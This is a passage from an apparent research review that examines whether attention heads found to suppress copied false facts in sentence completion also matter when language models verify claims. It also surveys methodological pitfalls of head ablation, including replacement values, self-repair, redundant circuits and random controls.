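One of their examples is the claim that Airbus produces the Honda SFX, with evidence that Honda does. The evidence should have moved Pythia towards "False", but "False" fell from 0.44 to 0.18, a scaled change of −0.59. "None" rose from 0.14 to 0.52, a change of +0.44 that counts against the model. "True" fell from 0.36 to 0.25, a change of −0.31 that counts in its favour. The score is about −0.73, which means the evidence moved Pythia away from the correct verdict.

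(The published formula also divides the total by three, which would keep every score between −1 and 1. The scores printed for individual claims match the undivided total, and several are above 1. If the averages follow the same practice, a perfect score is 3.)

They tried about 21 prompts and chose the ones that worked best on 390 samples from DRUID. The best prompts contained three solved examples. They also tested prompts with no examples, and the average scores were:

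| Dataset | Pythia, three examples | Pythia, no examples | Llama, three examples | Llama, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| ConflictQA | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| DRUID | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

The solved examples raised the score in every case except Pythia on CounterFact, the only combination that the head experiment uses. Its average score fell from 0.32 without examples to slightly below zero with them. Tuning the prompt on real claims may have contributed, since they are very different from CounterFact's short statements.

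Pythia may have responded to some of the evidence even though its average score was near zero. Both models followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence in the artificial datasets, and refuting evidence often moved them the wrong way, so positive scores for one kind may have cancelled negative scores for the other. The score also measures more than the effect of the evidence, because the prompts with and without evidence have different instructions and, in Pythia's three-example versions, a different false claim as an example.

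Individual examples give a better idea of what Pythia was doing. In these four, the probabilities go from the prompt without evidence to the prompt with it:

| Claim | Evidence | "False" | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Outdoor Council is headquartered in Perth | Copenhagen (refutes) | 0.36 → 0.34 | 0.03 → 0.26 |
| Honda SFX, produced by Airbus | Honda (refutes) | 0.44 → 0.18 | 0.14 → 0.52 |
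| Yahoo! Screen is owned by Sony | Sony (supports) | 0.51 → 0.12 | 0.04 → 0.47 |
| iPad, developed by Douglas | Douglas (supports) | 0.40 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.60 |

Adding evidence lowered "False" and raised "None" whether the evidence supported the claim or refuted it. Two more CounterFact examples in the paper follow the same pattern. Hagström and colleagues picked all six examples by hand, as good or bad cases, so they may not be typical. If they are, weakening the influence of the evidence would tend to raise "False", even on claims that the evidence had correctly refuted. A rise in "False" would then be a weak sign that the model had recalled a fact.

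In the Danish example, Pythia gave "True" a probability of 0.58 without evidence, well above "False", even though Ortu and colleagues had meant to select facts that Pythia completes correctly. A model can apparently complete "Danish Outdoor Council is headquartered in" with "Copenhagen" and still rate the claim that it is in Perth as more likely true than false. Suppressing the evidence can't make the model answer "False" if it would not have done so without the evidence. Pythia favoured "True" without evidence in three of the six examples.

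The interpretation of the head experiment depends heavily on which prompt it used. If it used the three-example prompt, Pythia was making little net use of the evidence on this dataset, and an effect as large as in completion would need explaining. If it used the prompt without examples, the effect is easier to understand but may not persist when three examples are added. A result from one prompt is weak support for a conclusion about claim verification in general.

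### From template sentences to real claims

Hagström and colleagues are themselves cautious about generalising, but from artificial data to real data, not from one format to another. CounterFact looks very different from the evidence a search engine returns:

| | CounterFact | DRUID |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of evidence | 45 characters | 745 characters |
| Evidence that repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 4.6% |
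| Words shared by claim and evidence, as Jaccard overlap | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Evidence insufficient to reach a verdict | 0% | 50% |

In their conclusion, they note that Ortu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used artificial datasets to find the components that handle context, and write that their own results "call into question the generalisability of the findings". This doubt is compatible with their claim that the mechanism survives reformatting, because the head experiment changed the format but kept the same facts and template sentences. Even a perfect result in that experiment would not show whether the heads matter for a real claim with a long web page as evidence.

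Attention scaling would be hard to apply to such a claim. One claim in DRUID is that coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes show whether the ingredients are safe. According to the evidence, no such colour code exists, and the blocks guide light sensors during manufacturing. No single word in that passage corresponds to "BBC", so an experimenter would have to decide which of many tokens the heads should attend to more.

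Pruning whole heads avoids this difficulty. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried it on real claims in *CUB*, using the method from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. For each model, they used CounterFact sentence completions that the model could answer from memory to choose which heads to prune. They then pruned those heads on three tasks: CounterFact completion, real search questions with Wikipedia passages, and verification of DRUID claims. They scored the version that prunes "memory heads" by how often the model gave the answer that the prompt supported.

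On CounterFact prompts with planted falsehoods, this version gave a perfect score to every model that didn't already have one. It produced no comparable improvement on the search questions or on DRUID. Averaged over models, it still helped when the evidence conflicted with what the model had learned, but it hurt performance when the evidence was irrelevant.

Harder questions and messier evidence could account for most of this drop, although it looks like evidence that heads found with sentence completion lose much of their value in claim verification. Better prompts and fine-tuning, which don't target particular heads, also gave perfect scores on CounterFact and nothing similar elsewhere. The search questions showed the same drop, and they aren't claims. DRUID also counts many insufficient passages as conflicting. The right answer for those passages is "None", which has no equivalent in the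 completion task.

*CUB* also chose how many heads to prune separately for each dataset, using 198 validation samples. The gains on DRUID stayed modest despite this tuning. But *CUB* keeps CounterFact as sentence completion, so the facts, the evidence and the format all differ between CounterFact and DRUID. Pruning the same heads on CounterFact facts rewritten as both true and false claims would isolate the effect of the format.

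## Repeating the intervention with other wordings, topics and models

Recasting a sentence as a claim changes the wording, the permitted answers and the prompt length at once. Several groups have made smaller changes while keeping the task a completion or a question. Their results show how stable the effect of these heads is across such changes, when the model doesn't have to judge a claim.

Most of the evidence comes from three 2025 reproductions of the original experiment, by Dotsinski and colleagues, Campregher and colleagues, and Wiegman and colleagues. They are not fully independent, since ML Anthology lists Maria Heuss as an author of all three and at least two of the teams adapted the original code and prompts. They are good checks on the original calculations, but weaker evidence that a team starting from scratch would find the same heads.

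### Which facts the models knew

Dotsinski and colleagues checked how many of the published prompts the models complete correctly when no falsehood comes first. Pythia 6.9B ranked the true answer first for 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts, but GPT-2 did so for only 5,179.

They then pooled the prompts and built a new set for each model. They kept a prompt if the model completed the plain sentence correctly and gave either the true or the planted answer when the falsehood came first. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2, 10,697 for Pythia and 13,120 for Llama 3.1 8B. The second condition removes every prompt on which the unmodified model gives another word, so "neither" answers start at zero and can only increase.

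Most of the original findings about attention blocks and heads held in both models. One claim did not hold in Pythia, where the signal for the true answer was strongest at the words expressing the relation, such as "was developed by", rather than at the subject.

On the cleaner set, which leaves out the unknown facts, GPT-2 with the two heads scaled by 5 gave 2,722 factual answers out of 6,098, or about 45%. If missing knowledge were the main reason the intervention works on only about half of the prompts, removing those facts should have raised the share well above 50%. The comparison is loose because the pooled set contains some different facts, but scaling the heads clearly doesn't always make GPT-2 answer with a fact it knows.

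The check on Pythia is mostly reassuring for claim verification. If Hagström and colleagues built their claims from the Pythia prompts, about 9% of the claims concern facts that Pythia can't complete, and there is no obvious reason to expect Pythia to reject those claims from memory.

### Other opening words and sentence patterns

Every original prompt begins with "Redefine:". Dotsinski and colleagues tried five other openings on GPT-2, with and without scaling the two suppressing heads by 5. (They call the scaling "ablation", although it strengthens the heads.)

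| Opening | Factual answers, normal | Factual answers, heads scaled by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 4.98% | 46.15% |
| Assess | 6.38% | 49.13% |
| Validate | 6.28% | 50.16% |
| Verify | 4.26% | 42.74% |
| Fact Check | 3.39% | 32.12% |
| Review | 1.90% | 30.83% |

These percentages leave out answers that were neither true nor planted, which makes little difference here.

The prompts that open with "Verify" and "Fact Check" still test sentence completion, not claim verification. Given "Verify: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model has to supply a company, not a verdict. GPT-2 was slightly more likely to repeat the falsehood after "Fact Check" than after "Redefine". The table shows that changing the opening word can change the result of the intervention by almost 20 points without changing its direction.

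Campregher and colleagues changed the sentences themselves. One of their patterns was "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", and another began "Many people know iPhone." They used each pattern for the planted sentence, for the sentence to complete, or for both. These are some of the results for GPT-2, out of 10,000 prompts:

| Planted sentence | Sentence to complete | Factual answers, normal | Factual answers, heads scaled by 5 |
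|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 412 | 5,032 |
| Consider | Consider | 45 | 2,896 |
| Many people know | Many people know | 10 | 2,990 |
| Original | Consider | 603 | 6,175 |
| Consider | Original | 2,186 | 7,651 |

Scaling the heads by 5 produced more factual answers in all nine combinations tested, which is the best evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one exact sentence. The model copied the falsehood more when the two sentences followed the same pattern. In a verification prompt, the words just before the answer don't repeat the words just before "BBC", so the tendency to copy "BBC" should be weaker and the heads should have less to suppress.

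Other features of a verification prompt have the opposite effect. Supporting evidence repeats the falsehood, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that one extra copy of a false capital made every Pythia model prefer it to the true one in 85 to 97% of prompts. Verification prompts are also longer. When Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens of unrelated biology text between the false statement and the question, the rate at which Pythia 2.8B gave the false capital rose from 29% to 93%. Filler made of true statements about other capitals reduced that rate. Two formats could therefore produce similar curves because several such influences happened to cancel.

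Most of the experiments that scaled heads under different wordings used GPT-2, which may make the heads look more stable than they are in larger models. Across five ways of asking for a capital, the share of memorised answers varied by only 6.6 to 16.4 percentage points in the GPT-2 models. In Pythia, the variation grew with model size, from 22.6 points at 160 million parameters to 89.8 points at 12 billion.

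### From a sentence to a question

Dotsinski and colleagues also had a language model turn the second sentence into a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". This is closer to a change of task format, although the possible answers are still company names. They kept a question only if the tested model answered it correctly without the falsehood and gave either the true answer or the planted false one with it. That left 4,329 prompts for GPT-2.

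The question format alone raised GPT-2's factual answers to 49.8%, slightly more than scaling the heads had achieved in completion. Also scaling the heads by 5 raised the reported figure to 94.02%. But this figure excludes answers that were neither factual nor planted, which made up almost a third of all answers after scaling.

| GPT-2's answer to the question | Normal | Heads scaled by 5 |
|---|---|---|
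| True | 2,158 (49.8%) | 2,751 (63.5%) |
| Planted | 2,171 (50.2%) | 175 (4.0%) |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 (32.4%) |

Dotsinski and colleagues point out the missing answers themselves. Counting all the prompts, factual answers rose by about 14 points, not 44.

Scaling added far more factual answers in completion than in the question format. In completion with "Redefine:", it removed 2,617 planted answers and added 2,418 factual ones, a gain equal to 92% of the loss. With questions, it removed 1,996 planted answers and added only 593 factual ones, or 30%. The heads suppressed the planted answer more thoroughly in the question format, but the model mostly produced words that were neither the planted nor the factual answer.

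GPT-2 had answered all these questions correctly without the falsehood, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. The form of the prompt might explain it. "iPhone was developed by" almost forces the model to name a company, whereas an answer to a question can begin with "The" or "It". The published counts don't show which words replaced the planted answers, and the two sets contain somewhat different facts.

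The comparison between questions and completions therefore depends on the measure. The intervention reduces planted answers more with questions than with completions, but increases true answers less. A verification plot limited to "True" and "False" would not show such a difference.

For Pythia, the model in the verification experiment, Dotsinski and colleagues report logits for the question format but no scaling results. With no heads modified, Pythia on average gave the true answer a higher logit than the planted one when asked a question, the reverse of what happened in completion.

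### Answers hidden in product names

CounterFact contains many products whose names include the maker, such as the Honda Aviator and Microsoft Office 2007. A model can complete "Honda Aviator was developed by" by repeating a word from the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found that 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts and about 29% of the Pythia prompts leak the answer this way.

They ran the intervention separately on prompts that leaked the true answer, meaning they already contained it, and on prompts that didn't. With its heads scaled by 10, the best setting for the original prompts, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of the leaking prompts but only 23% of the others. On prompts without a leak, 45% of its answers were neither true nor planted. Given these rates and the size of each group, more than four-fifths of all the true answers came from leaking prompts.

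The scaling in the GPT-2 experiment strengthens attention to the planted answer but does not change attention to the subject. In "Honda Aviator was developed by Google. Honda Aviator was developed by", it suppresses "Google" but not "Honda". The supposed competition between a memory and a copied word may therefore be between two words that the model can copy from the prompt.

Pythia depends less on leaks. On prompts without a leak, scaling the heads still raised its factual answers from about 30% to about 40%, only half the 20-point gain that Ortu and colleagues reported for the full set.

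Leaks also matter in verification, where a model can compare two names rather than copy one as it can in completion. Given the claim that Airbus produces the Honda SFX, a model could answer "False" because "Honda" and "Airbus" don't match, without recalling anything about the product. If a head intervention affected both formats alike on such facts, this would be weak evidence that the formats draw on the same stored knowledge. Two of the example claims that Hagström and colleagues print, about the Honda SFX and Yahoo! Screen, contain a leak. Rerunning their test on the 7,145 Pythia prompts without a leak would remove this problem and require no new data.

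### Do the heads distinguish true from false?

Campregher and colleagues concluded from their test with true statements that the heads suppress any copied word, but Wiegman and colleagues describe the heads as "copy regulators" that penalise false copies and reward true ones.

The disagreement matters more for verification than for completion. In completion, both kinds of head would suppress "BBC" and so favour "Google". But a head that rewards true copies and penalises false ones must receive some information about whether the statement is true, which later layers could use to choose a verdict. A head that suppresses every copy carries no such information. Strengthening it could still change a verdict by weakening the influence of the evidence, but other parts of the model would have to judge whether the claim is true.

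The test with true statements is fairly direct evidence for general suppression. Accuracy dropped most at a factor of 10, where general disruption could explain some of the errors, but factual answers were already becoming less frequent at smaller factors in both GPT-2 and Pythia. The recast claims, which are all false, have no equivalent control.

### Different heads for different kinds of answer

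Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts by topic and found that more than half were about cars or computers. After scaling, true answers outnumbered planted ones for cars, computers, and internet and telecoms, but planted answers were still more common in every other topic.

Leaks could explain much of this, because nearly all the car and computer prompts ask who makes a product. Prompts about arts and entertainment tend to ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, which the name doesn't reveal. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open how much is due to leaks and how much to topic. They also tried another dataset, MQuAKE, and the intervention changed little in most topics. However, only 228 of its 8,346 prompts were usable.

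Campregher and colleagues tested the effects of subject type and answer type separately, using groups of 124 prompts. Changing the answer type altered the GPT-2 heads' scores far more than changing the subject type did. The differences were larger in Pythia. One of its three scaled heads, L20H18, favours the true answer mainly when that answer is a place or a language. It contributes little when the answer is an organisation, so it may hardly matter for a prompt about Geoffrey Hinton's employer.

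Another Pythia head, L24H5, favours the planted answer for places and the true answer for languages. Its score varies widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.78, but averages only 0.03, so a search based on averages would miss it. A list of important heads from one mixture of facts can therefore leave out heads that matter a great deal for some of those facts.

How this applies to verification depends on why the answer type matters. If it matters because of the word the model is about to produce, verification should rely on different heads, since switching from company names to "True" and "False" is a bigger change than switching from companies to languages. If it matters because of the word the head reads, the same heads should still be involved, since "BBC" is an organisation in both formats. The existing data can't separate these explanations because the true and planted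 answers to a prompt are always of the same type. Verification prompts would separate them, because the model reads a company name but has to produce a verdict.

Whether heads are useful across topics depends partly on how researchers choose them. Li and colleagues report that heads chosen for pruning on world capitals helped with official languages but not with company headquarters. Their own method uses only heads whose scaling helps, or at least does no harm, in each of three conditions, with no falsehood, a single false sentence or a false paragraph. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies in a second run. With heads chosen only on capitals, Gemma 2B's correct answers about company headquarters rose from 0.7% to 60.0% when one false sentence came first. Nobody in these studies chose heads that had to work in both completion and verification.

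### A newer model with less specialised heads

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B, which is close in size to Pythia 6.9B but newer than both Pythia and GPT-2 (2019). One head, L27H20, strongly favoured the planted answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads.

They tried switching off L27H20 and, separately, scaling by 5 the two heads that most favoured the true answer. Both interventions were only mildly effective, raising the share of factual answers from 15% to 22%. That is about 8% of the possible gain, compared with roughly 29% for Pythia.

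Dotsinski and colleagues think that Llama may divide the work among more heads, or that the logit lens may have failed to find the right ones. The lens picked up almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final logits for both answers appeared only in the last layer.

If Llama does spread the computation across many heads, intervening on more of them might help. Wiegman and colleagues found that strengthening several heads together in GPT-2 worked better than expected from their separate effects. But Li and colleagues found that intervening on too many heads can weaken the effect in Gemma 2B. Given a false paragraph, the model assigned the true answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the best head raised this to 0.12 and on the best three to 0.24, but on the best ten to only 0.14.

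Hagström and colleagues left Llama out of their head experiment. The intervention had a weak effect on Llama in completion, so testing the same heads in verification would have given little to compare. "Almost no difference" between formats might then just mean that the intervention did little in either.

### Completions that are guesses

The recast assumes that a model that completes a sentence correctly knows the fact, and that it can use the same knowledge to judge a claim. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström (who also led the verification study) and colleagues give reasons to doubt the first assumption. A model can correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish.

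They examined 1,209 CounterFact sentences that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, completes correctly. To find answers that don't depend on the subject, they replaced the subject with a word such as "It" or "She" and checked whether the same answer was still among the top ten predictions. To find answers guessed from the subject's name, they asked the model in which city or country the name is common. These two checks flagged 510 sentences. A third check flagged 365 sentences whose subjects get so few Wikipedia views that the model probably never memorised the fact, and about half of those were among the 510. Only 478 sentences, or 40%, passed all three checks.

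Some of the 478 may still be lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues call an answer confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings, but the CounterFact sentences they examined have only one wording each. A flag shows only that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it. GPT-2 XL may know that Giuseppe Angeli is Italian even if it could also guess this from the name. The sample is also for GPT-2 XL rather than Pythia and is much smaller than the 10,000 Pythia prompts, so the percentages may not hold for those prompts.

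Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for recalled facts, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text. They then blocked the last token's attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL. This reduced the probability of the answer by up to about 80% for recalled facts and 40% for guesses, but had almost no effect for shortcuts. They also added noise to the subject and restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The most important states were in middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject for recalled facts, and in late layers at the last token for guesses.

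An equal mixture of the three kinds of factual prompt gave roughly the same result as recalled facts alone, although the other two kinds, which made up two-thirds of the mixture, did not show that pattern when tested separately. An average over CounterFact can therefore look like evidence about recall even when many of the prompts don't involve recall. The head experiments also average over CounterFact, in both completion and verification.

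A shortcut that works in completion may not help a model judge a claim. Some CounterFact sentences end in "is affiliated with the religion of", and GPT-2 XL completes every flagged one with "Islam". If the person is Muslim, the answer counts as a known fact. But if the model has learned nothing about that person, it has no stored fact to use in rejecting the claim that they are Buddhist.

Something similar may explain the Danish Outdoor Council example, where Pythia leaned towards accepting the claim that the organisation is based in Perth. The word "Danish" could be enough to make "Copenhagen" the most likely next word, even if the model has no stored information about the council. Pythia would have to use the same clue to reject Perth when judging the claim, and it apparently didn't on that prompt.

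## What removing a head can and cannot show

Suppose removing a head makes a model answer "Google" where it used to answer "Apple". The answer depended on the head, but the result holds only for the prompts tested, the measure used and the value that replaced the head's output. Changing only the prompts can change the result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit traced on one variant of a task often fails on another.

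The result doesn't show what the head does. If the prompt contains the false statement about Google, the model might make this mistake after losing a head that recalls "Apple", one that carries the word "iPhone" to the last token, or one that suppresses "Google". The result also doesn't show that the head can produce the answer by itself. To test that, researchers keep a few components and ablate the rest.

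Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran this test on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit's task, indirect object identification (IOI), uses two-name sentences like those in Dahiya and Blondin's experiment, and the right answer is the name that appears only once. When averages replaced the other heads' outputs, the circuit's 26 heads gave the same answer as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. A set of heads can therefore be enough to do a task and still leave out much of what determines the model's answers. This matters for experiments with planted falsehoods, where researchers want to explain the wrong answers.

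### The replacement value

Li and Janson point out that replacing a component's output can harm the model by deleting information about the prompt or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, zeros can mislead later layers if the head never normally outputs them. Their alternative, optimal ablation, uses the fixed value that does the least damage across all the prompts. This value already carries no information about the individual prompt, so any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

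For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. This suggests that most of the damage measured by the usual methods comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a case where the conclusion depends on the replacement value. Qwen3 0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero cut the right letter's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same on every question, typically about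 2.5 and varying by about 0.1, so they could hardly contain information about Paris. The model needed these neurons to be active whatever the question was, although the zeroing result alone could suggest that they help it recall capitals. Claim verification also limits the model to a few permitted answers, so the model may rely there on similar components that support the answer format rather than recall the fact.

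Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. Their task is close to claim verification: four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a short statement is true or false, without evidence. They pair each true statement with a false version and compare a neuron's values on the two. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from the partner statement, and 0 puts it halfway, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. For a replacement value v, the dose is

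λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the normal one. For an invented neuron whose value is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, the methods give these doses:

| Replacement | New value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean over true and false statements | 5 | 0 | 0 |
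| Mean over false statements only | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | +5 |

Zero ablation moves this neuron five times as far towards "false" as a false statement normally does, whichever statement the model is reading, instead of removing the neuron's information. On a dataset where every statement is false, that would look like an improvement. Mean ablation over the same dataset would leave the neuron at 4, its normal value there, so the neuron would seem to do nothing. The recast CounterFact claims are all false, so a test of heads on those claims could run into either problem.

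Attention scaling can also push a head outside its normal range, since multiplying any weight above 0.2 by 5 gives a value above the usual maximum of 1.

### Later layers can compensate

Removing a head changes the input to every later layer, and sometimes those layers compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 facts to complete, with no planted falsehoods, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. When they replaced a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Some of the recovery came from later attention layers that promoted the answer more strongly, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit but now lowered it less.

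Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by removing single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3. They found such self-repair in several model families, including Pythia, but it was partial and very uneven. On some tokens it more than made up for the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

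They attribute very roughly 30% of self-repair to a step that researchers often ignore, in which the model divides the residual stream by its overall size just before the unembedding. Removing a head whose output pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. In Pythia 160M, this step alone could make the right token's logit rise when a head in the last layer was zeroed, even if that head had been raising the logit.

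Removing heads can understate their importance when other heads compensate. In the IOI circuit, three heads copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for their loss, and removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

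Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on in such cases, because the later component was already offsetting the head before it was removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression works like this, since a suppressing head has less to suppress when nothing promotes the word. In the true/false task, Ahmad and colleagues varied the value of one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those 68 counteracted the neurons. On the IOI circuit, however, only seven of the ten heads they could test fit this pattern, so the other three may be genuine backups.

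The effect of removing a head depends on both the head's own contribution and how later layers respond to its absence. If those layers compensate more in claim verification than in sentence completion, a head could contribute equally to both tasks but seem to matter only in completion. A head could also contribute more to one task than the other yet show the same effect in both, because later layers compensate for the difference.

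### Different subnetworks can do the same task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which two internal nodes each copy a yes/no input, and the output is "yes" if either node is "yes". Switching off one node never changes the output, so ablating them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Keeping only one node also gives the right output every time, so either one would pass a test of sufficiency as the whole explanation. Forcing either node to "yes" when the input is "no" does change the output, which shows that both can affect it. This is a reason to strengthen heads, as Ortu and colleagues did, as well as remove them.

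Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, a trained language model. They searched for a small set of connections that can do the IOI task by itself, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their union. Accuracy was 100% with either set alone. Removing either set from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

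By the usual tests, each set is both sufficient and necessary, although the sets are almost entirely different. The search optimises for these two properties, so it may assemble subnetworks that the intact model doesn't rely on in that form. Still, passing both tests can't show that a circuit is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers routinely write about "the circuit" for a task without stating that they assume there is only one.

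Subnetworks with similar scores can also behave very differently on new inputs. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles judging a claim against evidence. They then pruned the model 12 times with different random seeds, removing half of its components each time. All 12 subnetworks scored within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary test sentences. One harder test checks whether the model wrongly concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the actor ran, and on this test the subnetworks' accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

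Nine heads survived in every subnetwork, including much smaller ones that failed nearly all the hard tests. Four of the nine attend to words that appear in both sentences. This suggests that the model uses a shortcut, assuming that the second sentence follows from the first if it repeats the same words. If so, removing these heads might help on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut. The table shows the results of a test where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor advised the president" followed by "The president advised the doctor".

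| Heads removed from the full model | Ordinary sentences | Swapped subject and object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| L4H0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| L2H5, L3H7 and L4H0 | 80.4% | 3.6% |

The rest of the model apparently uses the word matching done by the "shortcut" heads to work out more complex relations, so removing those heads destroyed the model's ability to answer correctly when word matching alone is misleading. Anyone who tested L4H0 only on ordinary sentences would have concluded that it does almost nothing.

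The recast CounterFact data is more like the easy test, because its supporting evidence repeats the claim word for word. Two sets of heads could do equally well on it but perform differently on evidence from a real web page. But BERT is a small, older model, and Bhaskar and colleagues advise caution in applying their findings to models with 7 billion parameters or more.

### Many ways to stop a model reciting

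Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (October 2026) found in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* that removing several different sets of heads had much the same result. They looked for heads that a model could lose without getting worse at predicting text, choosing one set using Wikipedia articles and another using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. For comparison, they also removed the same number of heads at random, averaging over five draws. They then counted how many training sequences the model could still recite, meaning it reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32.

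The results for the sets chosen on Wikipedia text were as follows. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | Sequences recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| GPT-2 XL | 729 chosen | 473 | 9.16 |
| GPT-2 XL | 729 random | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 6.9B | None | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 chosen | 3,500 | 6.73 |
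| Pythia 6.9B | 374 random | 4,751 | 17.20 |

The set chosen on LAMBADA was different and smaller, with 244 heads in Pythia 6.9B. Removing it left 7,222 sequences, compared with 7,503 after removing 244 random heads.

In GPT-2 XL, pruning random heads suppressed recitation more than pruning the chosen heads did. However, the paper reports identical random-pruning counts for GPT-2 XL whether 729 or 558 heads were removed, which may be a copying error, so the Pythia figures are safer to rely on. Random pruning also badly damaged the models, so pruning the chosen heads is clearly the better way to stop a model reciting its training data.

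Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across many heads. That may be right, but slight, general damage to the model would also cause a large drop on their measure, because a recitation fails if one of its 32 tokens is wrong. If Pythia got each token right 95% of the time, independently, it would complete only about 19% of the sequences (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), close to the 17.5% it still completed after pruning. Small errors from many unrelated causes could produce the same drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that the heads store memories or that the different sets do the same job.

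Equal effects on completions and verdicts also don't show that the two share a mechanism, since an intervention may damage two different mechanisms that are about equally fragile.

### Controls that narrow the possibilities

The simplest control is to remove random heads, as Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*. They tested 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on continuing abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Some heads, which they call novelty heads, attend to the element that stands out, much as people look at it. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 of these heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, but removing 800 random heads lowered the median accuracy to below 50%. The drop from removing novelty heads therefore doesn't show that they help with the task.

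For comparison, they ranked heads by how much copying each one's output into a scrambled prompt restored the right answer. Removing the top 12.5% in this ranking lowered accuracy by an average of 43 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. These heads matter for the task in a way that the novelty heads don't.

The random heads used for comparison should come from the same layers as the chosen heads, as they did in Campregher and colleagues' test on GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers has large effects even though those layers add almost nothing directly to the answer, so a random sample with more early heads than the chosen set would make the comparison unfair.

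Gong and colleagues used a stricter test to check whether the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the three name-copying heads. They tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-copying heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads.

Passing a random control doesn't show that neurons hold the relevant information. The 12 neurons in the capital-city experiment passed one easily, but a second control, which gave them their values from similar questions, showed that they held no detectable information about capitals.

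Testing other tasks helps separate heads that handle facts from heads that the model needs for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating circuits found for other tasks. If the damage is equal, the circuit isn't specific to its task.

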